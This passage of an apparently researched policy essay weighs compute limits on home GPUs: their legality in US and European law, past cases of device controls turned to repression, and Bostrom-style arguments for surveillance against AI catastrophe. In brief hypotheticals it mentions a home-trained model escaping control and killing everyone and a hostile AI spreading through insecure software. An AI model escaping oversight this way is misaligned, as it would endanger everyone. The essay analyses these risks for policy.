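Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The United Nations committee that monitors the covenant says that even interference authorised by law must be reasonable. The covenant has little force in the two countries that would lead the draft treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts. China's constitution protects homes and correspondence, but Chinese courts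 cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution.

### Three measures compared

| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| A chip that silently caps its training speed | Probably lawful for new cards | Probably lawful if the rule is public and the cap is fixed |
| A compulsory usage report | Unsettled, with a better chance for a rare total than for detailed readings | Detailed reports from everyone would probably be unlawful without a serious threat to national security |
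| A home inspection after an alarm | Needs a warrant, and a classifier's alarm would not be enough | Needs clear legal authority, strong evidence and normally a judge's approval |

The speed cap collects no information, so in the United States it would not be a search. Congress can regulate products sold across state lines, and courts usually uphold such rules if they have a rational purpose. But a compulsory update that slowed a card its owner had already bought might be a seizure, which the Supreme Court defines as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of property. Owners could also demand compensation.

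European courts give governments considerable freedom to control how people use property, but the law imposing the control must be clear and public. A compute cap could run without notifying the user, but a secret threshold that manufacturers could change without telling anyone would not meet that requirement.

The legality of the usage report is the hardest to predict. An American court could compare it to a bank's cash report or to the beeper inside a suspect's house. The outcome could depend on details such as how often the card reported, whether it identified the owner and who could see the result. Requiring owners to report their own violations would create another problem, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered sawn-off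 shotgun because registering it would have meant confessing to a crime. An automatic report from the GPU might avoid this problem because the owner would not be making a statement.

The alarm's accuracy matters a great deal for the inspection. In the example based on Rahman and Tajdari's tests, only about one flag in 3,100 was correct. American courts refuse to put a number on probable cause, but a judge would be very unlikely to accept those odds. A trustworthy FLOP total above the limit would be better evidence, but rendering and cryptocurrency mining also produce high totals, so investigators would probably need something more, such as messages about the project.

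A regulator might ask for an administrative warrant instead. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required warrants for housing inspections but let judges approve them for a whole area, without evidence of a violation in any particular home. It allowed this partly because the inspectors were looking for things like faulty wiring, not for evidence of crimes or details of people's personal lives. Reading someone's training data would be much more intrusive.

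In Europe, the evidence would also have to justify both entering the home and reading the files. German law normally requires a judge's order for a home search. If the computer belonged to a doctor or lawyer, investigators would have to follow further safeguards for confidential records.

### What an emergency could change

American police can act without a warrant if waiting would be too dangerous. *Riley* gives the example of a suspect sending messages to an accomplice who is about to set off a bomb. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks set up to find drugs, but said that a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. If investigators learned that a home computer was hours away from finishing a catastrophically dangerous model, they could probably enter at once. But a prohibited run on one card could take months, and officials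 who had known about it for a week would have had time to ask a judge for a warrant.

These exceptions cover particular emergencies, not permanent monitoring. The American constitution gives the government no general power to suspend the Fourth Amendment, although judges have often deferred to the government in wartime. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision it repudiated in 2018.

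European countries can formally suspend some rights, including privacy, during a war or other public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The danger must be actual or imminent, and the measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain used this power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency, and said that governments need not wait for a disaster before acting. But it ruled against the detentions because they treated foreigners differently from British citizens who posed the same kind of threat.

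That reasoning gives governments some room to act before anyone has built a dangerous AI, but experts still disagree about how likely such a model is and when it might arrive. A compute limit might also have to last for decades, while the United Nations committee says that emergency measures must be temporary. The European court has been more flexible about how long such measures last, and the EU's Court of Justice lets governments renew their retention orders if the threat continues.

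The law on monitoring how people use finished models is even less settled. Ansari notes that the legal rules for this are less developed than the technology. Both legal systems would probably protect records of private chatbot conversations much more strongly than counts of arithmetic operations.

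## When have controls on personal devices served repression?

Legal limits on monitoring protect people only where the government obeys its courts. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, police made residents install an app that searched their phones for forbidden files, and people have gone to prison for sharing files of that kind. The police wanted the app for surveillance from the start, so it is poor evidence that a government would misuse a system meant to stop dangerous AI. Controls introduced for other purposes, such as app stores and contact-tracing apps, provide better evidence, some of it from democracies.

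### Two orders that governments withdrew

In May 2009 the Chinese government told computer makers to put a filter called Green Dam on every new PC from 1 July, saying it would protect children from harmful websites. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, a study by internet censorship researchers, found that the program also blocked political and religious material. If someone typed the web address of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, into a text editor, Green Dam closed the editor.

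An early update to Green Dam removed most of its pornography filters but kept the political ones. The OpenNet Initiative thought this was probably a mistake. *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) found that the same update disabled blacklists apparently copied from an American filtering program, which may explain why the pornography filters were removed. The paper also reported that any website could take control of a PC running Green Dam. The developer soon fixed that flaw, but the researchers found another in about an hour. If Green Dam had become compulsory, each flaw would have exposed nearly every new PC in China.

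Twenty-two international business groups, the European Union and the United States opposed the rule, warning that it might break China's trade commitments, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Delays Software Rule*. A Beijing lawyer also challenged its legality. One day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the requirement, saying manufacturers needed more time. In August a minister said the government would not require the filter on personal computers, though schools and internet cafes would still have to use it, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Minister* (2009). By October some schools and cafes had removed the filter or never installed it, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009).

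On 28 November 2025 India's government privately told Apple, Samsung, Xiaomi and other companies to put an app called Sanchar Saathi on new phones within 90 days, in a form that users could not delete, according to New India Abroad's *India revokes order to preload cybersecurity app on smartphones after outcry* (2025). People can use the app to report fraud and to check a phone's IMEI, the number that identifies it to mobile networks. TelecomTV's *India's swift U-turn over mandatory mobile security app* reports that manufacturers also had to "endeavour" to add the app to phones already in use. The government revoked the order within a week.

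Reuters revealed the order on 1 December. Politicians, privacy campaigners and technology companies objected, and the government dropped it on 3 December. The Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) states that users could remove the app whenever they wanted. But the order had required companies to ensure that nobody disabled or restricted the app's functions, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025). The order never took effect, so this was not a case of repression. However, the government did not withdraw the order's legal basis, which LiveLaw's *Centre Withdraws Direction For Mandatory Pre-Installation Of Sanchar Saathi App* identifies as a 2024 telecom security rule.

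In both countries, the companies that would have had to install the software had their own reasons to object, and the opponents won before the deadline. A control built into a chip would be harder to withdraw, because the circuits would still be in every card already sold even if a government promised not to use them.

### Phones in Xinjiang and computers in North Korea

In 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang began requiring people to install an app called Jingwang Weishi on their phones. Researchers working for the Open Technology Fund, an American internet-freedom group, analyzed the app. They found that it calculated a hash of each picture, recording, video and text file in the phone's external storage and compared it with a list it had downloaded. If a file matched, the app prompted the owner to delete it and sent the file's details to a server, along with the phone's number and IMEI. The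 researchers found no obvious hidden back door, but this scanning and reporting was enough to make the app useful to the police.

The app worked much like the photo scanner that Apple later abandoned, but without Apple's threshold of about 30 matches or its restriction to images of child abuse. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2023) analysed a leaked police database and found that the app had made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in nine months. The app found listed files on 1,400 of them, about one phone in 860. Of the roughly 1,000 different files that matched, 57 percent were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran, and only 4 percent called for violence.

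The proportions look different when counted by phone. About 42 percent of the flagged phones contained violent or gruesome material, and 12 percent contained ordinary religious files. But having a gruesome video does not make someone a terrorist. The punishments were also severe. A Uyghur man told Human Rights Watch that a 60-year-old cellmate had received a six-year sentence for sending his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, and that she had received three years for passing it to a friend.

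Police in Xinjiang combined records from many sources to pick out "untrustworthy" people, and using too much electricity could count against someone. A compute regulator searching for homes with a constant heavy load would need the same kind of electricity records.

North Korea controls devices even more closely, though outsiders know this mainly from a few smuggled devices and people who have escaped. In 2015 the German researchers Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess showed that the country's Red Star operating system secretly marked documents, pictures and videos with a code based on the computer's hard-disk serial number. Each computer that handled a file could add its own mark, which would let investigators trace how a forbidden film had spread. If the user tampered with certain protected files, the computer restarted.

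The following year, Grunow, Schiess and a colleague examined a North Korean tablet that opened a file only if the government or the tablet itself had signed it. The tablet also took screenshots that its owner could view but not delete. A North Korean phone that the BBC obtained in 2024 took a screenshot every five minutes and stored the images where the user could not open them. Two escapees with technical training told researchers in 2022 that they had bypassed the signature check on their phones, but few North Koreans have the equipment or knowledge to do that.

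These cases show how a police state can use signatures, device numbers and automatic reports, but they don't establish that a system designed for another purpose would come to be used for repression.

### Controls that governments turned to another use

Russia comes closer to a case of repurposing. In 2019 its parliament amended the consumer protection law to require manufacturers to install Russian apps on new phones, computers and televisions. Supporters presented this as help for elderly consumers and for Russian companies facing foreign competition, according to *Russia*, by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. The government chose the apps by decree, so in September 2025 it could add Max, a messaging app from the state-controlled company VK, without a new law.

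The government also removed alternatives to Max by blocking Signal in 2024 and WhatsApp and Telegram in 2026. It told banks to stop using foreign messengers with customers, and a new law requires property managers to contact tenants through Max, according to DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026). DFRLab, which investigates online influence and repression, thinks Russia's security service can probably obtain the data Max stores.

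InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026), based on nine weeks of tests by a digital-security group, found that VK's servers can read every message sent on Max. When the app detected a virtual private network (VPN), which people use to reach blocked websites, it stopped working until the user turned the VPN off. VK can also switch functions on or off for a single account without an update or any visible sign, so two people with the same version may have apps that behave differently.

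InterSecLab collected no evidence that anyone had used these functions against a particular person, and Russian state media deny that Max is a spying app. Some Russian officials evidently have doubts, since they keep Max on a separate phone, and some remove that phone's microphone and camera, according to a Reuters report in Aaj News, *Two phones and an app*. It is debatable whether the 2019 law was ever innocent, since ARTICLE 19 warned while the bill was in parliament that it would restrict how people communicate. But the law's official purpose was consumer protection, and six years later the government used it to spread a messenger that does not protect its users from the state.

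App stores are a clearer example of controls that were built for other reasons and later used for repression. Apple and Google approve apps partly to keep out malware, and iPhones in most countries accept apps only from Apple's store. In September 2021, as a parliamentary election began in Russia, both companies removed a voting-advice app run by allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Chinese authorities have also made app stores remove encryption tools and a popular Quran app, according to Human Rights Watch.

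The same companies have also blocked government surveillance. In 2019 Kazakhstan's mobile operators told customers in the capital to install a state security certificate, supposedly to protect them against hackers. The certificate let the government read encrypted web traffic, and researchers found that the government was using it to intercept traffic to social networks and messaging services. Apple, Google and Mozilla changed their browsers to reject the certificate. They could do this because they controlled the browsers from outside the country, whereas in the Russian case the companies had employees whom the government could pressure.

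Democracies have fewer documented cases of this kind, and the abuses are usually smaller. According to Poland's prosecutor general, the country's agencies used Pegasus, Israeli spyware sold for fighting terrorism and serious crime, against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many may have been legitimate targets, but one was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked his phone 33 times that year. Pegasus breaks into phones through security flaws, so the case is better evidence of how officials use secret access than of how they use compulsory controls.

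A German case is less serious but more relevant. Restaurants recorded their guests with an app called Luca so that health officials could warn them about COVID-19 infections. German law prohibited any other use of the records, and reading them required keys from both the restaurant and the health office. After a man died in a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, police looking for witnesses asked for the records. The health office simulated an infection, the restaurant cooperated, and police contacted 21 guests. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no legal basis and apologised. The police were not persecuting anyone, but the two-key system did not stop them because both keyholders agreed to help.

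### Which parts of a compute limit could a government reuse?

A police state can already raid a dissident's home and take the computer. Enforcement hardware would add most to that power where it let officials act secretly, against many people at once, or in other countries. The table gives one possible abuse of each part and a safeguard against it.

| Part of the system | Use against a dissident | Safeguard |
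|---|---|---|
| Power to push firmware | Sending a journalist's computer an update that copies the screen | A public log of updates, with chips that refuse any update not in it |
| Approved-software list | Removing an encrypted messenger from the list | Hardware that can check only programs sent to the GPU |
| Device identity | Tracing an anonymous leaflet to the computer that produced it | Anonymous attestation and no register of owners |
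| Remote off-switch | Disabling an opposition newspaper's computers before an election | One licence shared by every chip, so that nobody can single out a device |

**Firmware.** In 2009 Etisalat, a mobile operator in the United Arab Emirates, offered its roughly 145,000 BlackBerry customers an update that was supposed to improve performance. BlackBerry's maker said it was surveillance software. Customers had become suspicious because the update drained their batteries. A public log of updates would let outside experts examine every one without relying on a noticeable fault like this, and would prevent anyone from secretly sending a special version to one person.

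The log would not protect people from a hostile government that held the signing keys. Max suggests that the log could be evaded by sending everyone the same update, containing an ordinary-looking function that a server could later turn on for particular people. A government with the keys could also issue an update that made chips ignore the log. Experts might notice, but they could not stop it. Requiring other parties to sign would help only if the government could not pressure or persuade all of them.

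Max and the app stores show how easily a government can change a software list for political reasons. If a list of permitted training programs is enforced only inside the GPU, whoever controls the list can't stop someone from using a text editor or sending a plain message. That limit would hold even after the loss of the keys if it was built into the chip's physical design. But browsers and video calls also use the GPU, so a hostile government could still make them slow or unreliable. If the regulator also controlled the operating system, only policy would stop it from extending the list from training programs to all programs.

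**Device identity.** In 1983 Romania's communist government made typewriter owners register their machines with the police and provide samples of the type, so the police could identify who wrote anonymous leaflets. A register of GPUs could serve a similar purpose if the chips signed reports or, like North Korean computers, marked files.

Of the four safeguards, anonymous attestation gives the most lasting protection to information that already exists. A government that seized the issuer's keys still could not work out which computer had sent an old report without also extracting the secret from that computer. But it could refuse anonymous reports and demand named ones from then on. A register does not protect past information in this way, because the next government inherits any list of owners compiled for AI safety.

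In 2015, authorities in Xinjiang cut off the mobile service of people who had used VPNs or foreign messaging apps, and told them to go to the police to get it back. If each GPU needed a separate licence, a government could disable a person's computer in much the same way. A shared licence of the kind Buterin proposed would prevent this, because a government that held the shared key would have to switch off its own hospitals and banks as well. This protection depends on the chips having no second key for individual shutdowns.

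That disruption might not deter a hostile government. When Russian authorities disrupted messaging apps in Yakutia during protests in January 2024, card payments also failed in some shops, banks and post offices, according to Human Rights Watch. Local authorities called the disruption maintenance work. A shared licence would protect individual dissidents from such a government, but not a whole population.

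A permanent cap on a chip's training speed has none of these four parts, so a hostile government would gain no new way to watch or punish anyone. But regulators could not tighten the cap on cards already in people's homes. If better algorithms made those cards dangerous, regulators would want the powers that are easiest to abuse.

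## Does the risk of catastrophe justify pervasive oversight?

The best-known argument for accepting mass surveillance to prevent a catastrophe is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argues that some future invention could be so destructive and so easy to use that a civilisation could survive it only by watching everyone. This argument justifies monitoring home computers only if several premises hold. The weakest are that milder measures would not be enough and that monitoring would work, so even someone who expects AI to be extremely dangerous could reject the conclusion.

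### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and each explanation would have spread the secret. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal either.

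Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the state of the world today. States cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation.

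Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | A few people who want destruction | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Powerful states with a reason to strike | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Many people who each do a little harm | Rules that every country enforces |
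| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who don't know about the danger | More caution, though Bostrom thinks this is weak |

For Type 1, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom says that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output, and savings from preventing ordinary crime would probably cover it. The $140 is hypothetical, and he does not work out what the tags, data storage and staff would cost.

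Bostrom deliberately focuses on the case for such surveillance. He says little about the downsides, which he considers well known, and does not judge whether it would be desirable overall. He told Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*). He claims only that a possible black ball is one reason in favour, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He thinks this is an open question, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

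### Reckless builders

Bostrom's case for policing individuals depends on what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A hobbyist who trains a powerful model to cure a disease or get rich is not one of them, and would die too if the model escaped control and killed everyone.

Type 0 seems closer because it covers accidents, but Bostrom reserves it for technologies with a hidden danger, which people would have developed even if they had all decided together. The danger of AI is not hidden, since many researchers already warn about it, and a hobbyist who broke a compute limit would be defying a collective decision. In a footnote, Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to someone more reckless. Companies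 and states are more likely to face that choice than a person at home.

The best match is the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from another of his footnotes. If many people share a goal but judge the risks differently, and any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose 10,000 people could train a dangerous model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly deciding it is safe and going ahead. On average ten would train it, and the chance that nobody would is about 1 in 22,000.

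Reckless builders may far outnumber people who want to end the world, but they are easier to influence. Bostrom thinks deterrence is inadequate because some attackers would not care about getting caught. But most hobbyists would care about a fine or prison, and better evidence of the danger might change their minds.

His argument also mainly concerns acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, such as blowing up a city. But training an AI model is an ordinary activity, and experts disagree about when it would become dangerous.

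### The argument for home computers

Applied to personal computers, the argument has five premises:

1. Individuals or small groups could train a catastrophic AI on hardware they own.
2. Some of them would do it if nobody stopped them.
3. No milder measure would stop them.
4. Monitoring personal devices would stop them.
5. The monitoring would do less harm than it prevented.

Matthew Barnett (2023), who is not the Barnett at MIRI, supports the first premise in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay that argues against such a pause. He starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Over 30 years, or roughly 10^9 seconds, that comes to about 10^24 operations, so it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with 10^24 FLOP. The draft treaty would ban training at this same level. The brain also runs on only 12 watts, about a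 fiftieth of what an RTX 5090 draws.

The comparison with the brain does not show when engineers could match it. It leaves out the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution shaped the brain, and engineers may need a very long time. A model as capable as one person would also not obviously threaten eight billion others. Matthew Barnett would presumably answer that software is easy to copy. One successful run at home could lead to thousands of copies, some of them on other people's consumer devices.

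Critics of the second premise point out that few people want a catastrophe, and that those who do are rarely competent. Bostrom replies that a few may be enough, because nobody knows whether a new technology would require one attacker or thousands. If the number required is about equally likely to fall in each power of ten, halving the number of dangerous people matters only in a narrow range of cases. He suggests it would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so those figures correspond to uncertainty across six or three powers of ten, respectively.

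By the same reasoning, a monitoring system that caught nine out of ten builders would reduce their number by one power of ten, which would remove only a sixth to a third of the risk. Cutting 1,000 prohibited runs to ten removed almost all the risk in the earlier example because that example assumed each run had a known and very small chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Would milder measures be enough?

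**Limits on hardware.** The most important difference between home AI training and the easy nuclear bombs Bostrom imagines is that the bombs need only common materials like glass and metal, while only a few factories can make advanced chips. Governments could cap chip production or require new consumer chips to be slow at training, without watching anyone use them.

Matthew Barnett doubts that hardware restrictions would last. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips 1,000 percent more expensive, progress might undo the increase in about a decade. But chips might not keep improving at that rate, because the ban could apply to the factories that improve them. The graphics cards already in homes are a more serious problem, because a limit on production would not affect them.

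Governments should probably look for hidden clusters before they monitor gaming computers, though. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026, the remaining 1.5 percent would have about as much computing power as a million RTX 5090s. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* expects a secret project to have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Such a project could still do prohibited training long before a hobbyist could.

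**Limits on research.** Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, but they would do it partly because the compute needed to build AI is falling steadily. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate, and another such jump might come with little warning. Finally, someone might find a way to build AI that does not use deep learning and needs far less compute.

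Slower research could delay home training for a long time. At the threefold yearly rate, one RTX 5090 would need just under ten years of progress to match today's 10^26 FLOP models. If restrictions cut that rate to 1.5-fold, the wait would be 26 years, and at 1.2-fold it would be 58. One unexpected sevenfold jump would shorten the 26-year wait by about five years.

Matthew Barnett thinks stopping this research would itself require global monitoring and a police force to suppress what people normally consider free speech. He argues that progress comes mostly from small experiments and ideas that researchers share online. However, some of the largest known gains appeared only at large scale. Officials would also share Szilard's problem, because people could learn where to look from a list of forbidden research topics.

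Scher and colleagues hope to keep the restrictions narrow. Besides interviewing researchers, inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This would mean watching at most tens of thousands of researchers, thousands of times fewer people than monitoring 100 million home computers would affect. The difference would shrink if AI systems enabled amateurs to do the same research. For now, restricting research seems less intrusive than monitoring homes, even though it would seriously limit scientific freedom.

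Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Better vaccines would make an engineered disease less deadly, for example, and more secure software would give a hostile AI fewer ways to spread. Some of his critics go further and argue that fast progress is the best protection, because it produces remedies sooner.

Scher and colleagues reply that attack may be much cheaper than defence in some fields, such as biological weapons. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage for a while. During a halt to AI development, defenders could keep using existing models, but they could not train stronger ones to match whatever someone had built illegally. Defensive technology is therefore most convincing against people who misuse a model of roughly known ability, and nobody knows how to prepare a defence against an AI much smarter than its defenders.

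In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random. He proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that governments can identify dangerous technologies before anyone develops them. The map would not need to cover every detail, just as a mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part by understanding how groups of parts work together. For AI, a map might identify which advances would make home training possible. It would have to be fairly accurate to be useful, but researchers still cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

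A supporter of monitoring could say that the third premise is still true because any of these measures might fail, but monitoring might fail too. A fair comparison would require estimates of how much risk would remain after governments had combined the milder measures, and how much of that remaining risk monitoring could remove.

### From watching devices to watching people

The fourth premise faces the technical problems described earlier, including broken locks, false alarms and old graphics cards that never go online. Bostrom's panopticon would avoid many of them because it watches people instead of devices. He notes that the authorities would not have to break encryption if they could see everything people typed and everything on their screens. A tag could record someone setting up an old computer in a garage, even if the computer sent no reports.

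This creates a conflict between the fourth and fifth premises. A modest system of GPU meters would do limited harm, but the people it was meant to catch could evade it. To close the gaps, a government would need registers, searches and eventually cameras in homes, which make it harder to argue that the harm would be small. Evidence about the harm of simple meters therefore cannot be combined with evidence that pervasive surveillance is effective to justify either system.

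The panopticon would still make mistakes. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the earlier example, workload classification would flag about 3,100 owners for every offender. An investigation is much less serious than prison, but that ratio is 31 times worse than the one Bostrom thinks people might accept after a disaster, and no such disaster has happened.

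The monitoring would also have to be worldwide. Bostrom writes that if a single person could unleash the danger, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls. He compares a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other countries might then have to force a democracy to monitor its citizens.

### Would a long pause need a police state?

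Matthew Barnett thinks a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government. Any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens even though the rewards for being one are much smaller. A world government might have to go to war with countries that refused to join, and as training became cheaper it would have to control individuals too.

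A temporary pause could also become permanent. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Plan A would allow its pause to continue indefinitely if researchers could not find a way to make AI safe, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

Other opponents of a pause argue that the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which could ruin humanity's future as thoroughly as extinction. If they are right, pervasive oversight can't be justified just by saying that losing privacy is better than dying, because the oversight could also lead to catastrophe.

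A commenter on Matthew Barnett's essay wrote that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett was less confident, noting that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. If the commenter is right, the danger of tyranny is small, but the pause would probably end around the time home training became possible and so fail to prevent the disaster that the monitoring was meant to stop.

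Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but think that continuing to race towards superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They estimate that perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it at all. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander similarly warns that one company might win the race and take all the income that workers around the world now earn.

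Plan A tries to spread this power. It predicts that by 2035 the plan would lead to about ten AI companies, in three to six countries, with at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Séb Krier objected that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to allow and cap the world's computing power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the proposed deal would not create a central planner.

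The comparison with a race is a good argument for halting development in large data centres, but a weaker one for monitoring homes. If governments adopted the halt without home monitoring, companies still could not legally build a superintelligence. Home monitoring would reduce only the chance that a small group built one illegally, while adding a new way to control the whole population.

Repression might create some of the people it was meant to stop. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists. By Bostrom's reasoning, even doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk by only about 5 or 10 percent, so this effect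 seems less important than the direct danger of tyranny.

### How AI reduces the number of watchers

A government that wants to watch everyone has traditionally needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse, leak or defect. In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people, and even more informers.

AI could greatly reduce the staff needed. If all 8.3 billion people wore freedom tags and AI selected one minute of each person's recordings every month for a human to check, about 860,000 officers could do the checking, or one for every 9,600 people. Without AI, watching everyone all the time would take more than four officers per person. The one-minute figure is invented, but even checking ten minutes a month would take a smaller share of the population than the Stasi employed.

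A compute monitor could run with even fewer people. Software could add up each card's computation and disable any card that passed the limit, so perhaps only the software's operators and the holders of its signing keys would have to cooperate. If they decided to use the system against political opponents, there might be no local police officer or informer who could stop them by refusing to help.

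Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it needs permission from several independent bodies to operate, and he wants both people and AI to check the freedom officers. These safeguards would restore some of the protection that a large staff provides by accident, but only if the bodies were truly independent and the system stopped when one of them refused.

### Which probabilities decide the matter?

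A simple expected-loss comparison can show where people disagree. Treat an AI catastrophe as a loss of 1, and measure everything else against it. Monitoring is worthwhile if

p × e > t × k + c

Here p is the chance that someone causes a catastrophe by training an AI on home hardware despite the milder measures, and e is the share of that risk that monitoring would remove. The chance that monitoring leads to a lasting tyranny that would not otherwise have happened is t, and k is how bad that tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Finally, c measures the ordinary burdens of monitoring, such as expense, lost privacy and false accusations.

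All the numbers in the table are illustrative. The table assumes that tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe (k = 0.5) and that the ordinary costs are as bad as a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe (c = 0.1%).

| Illustrative case | p | e | t | Benefit | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, effective monitoring | 10% | 80% | 2% | 8% | 1.1% | Monitor |
| High risk, most offenders evade it | 10% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 1.1% | Nearly even |
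| Milder measures remove most of the risk | 1% | 80% | 2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | Don't monitor |
| High risk, but tyranny is also likely | 10% | 80% | 20% | 8% | 10.1% | Don't monitor |

If the chance of tyranny is 2 percent, effective monitoring is worthwhile once p exceeds about 1.4 percent. If monitoring removes only a tenth of the risk, p has to exceed 11 percent. Whether monitoring is worthwhile can therefore depend as much on how well it works as on how dangerous AI is.

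The value of p is easy to overestimate. Scher and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey at top AI conferences, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That figure covers AI built by anyone, and companies and governments account for most of the danger. p covers only home training, and it is the product of several probabilities. For example, if there is a 30 percent chance that home training becomes powerful enough during the period, a 50 percent chance that someone then does it despite the milder measures, and a 10 percent chance that the result is catastrophic, p is 1.5 percent. That is barely enough to justify even very effective monitoring.

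In such a close case, a measure with lower costs could remove the justification for monitoring. Suppose that a fixed speed cap on new chips would remove 30 percent of this risk, with ordinary costs of 0.1 percent and no added risk of tyranny. Its benefit of 0.45 percent would exceed its costs, and it would lower p to 1.05 percent, which is no longer enough to justify adding the monitoring.

People also disagree about k. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today might consider tyranny far better than extinction, because most of those people would survive it. Someone who cares most about future generations might consider a permanent tyranny almost as bad as extinction, and would need much stronger evidence before accepting the risk of tyranny.

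### Acting before the evidence is clear

In 2023, Matthew Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but said that the arguments so far fell well short of showing that such a catastrophe was imminent. He thought they relied too much on abstract reasoning and too little on how real AI systems behaved. The obvious compromise is to start monitoring only once the danger is clear.

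Bostrom warns that waiting for a threat to appear before building a surveillance system might be too late. The system takes years to build, and someone could publish a simple method of mass destruction at any time. He suggests building it in advance without using it fully, but acknowledges that this would be a kind of "turnkey totalitarianism" that a bad government could switch on.

His warning is less urgent for home computers, since a prohibited run on one card could take months and researchers can track the fall in training costs each year. But on-chip controls would take years to become widespread, so governments could not wait until the last year to redesign home hardware. They could prepare by putting fixed caps in new chips, keeping better records of large chip purchases and agreeing in advance on which research to restrict. These steps do not require a dormant monitoring system in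 every home, which a later government could turn on for its own reasons.
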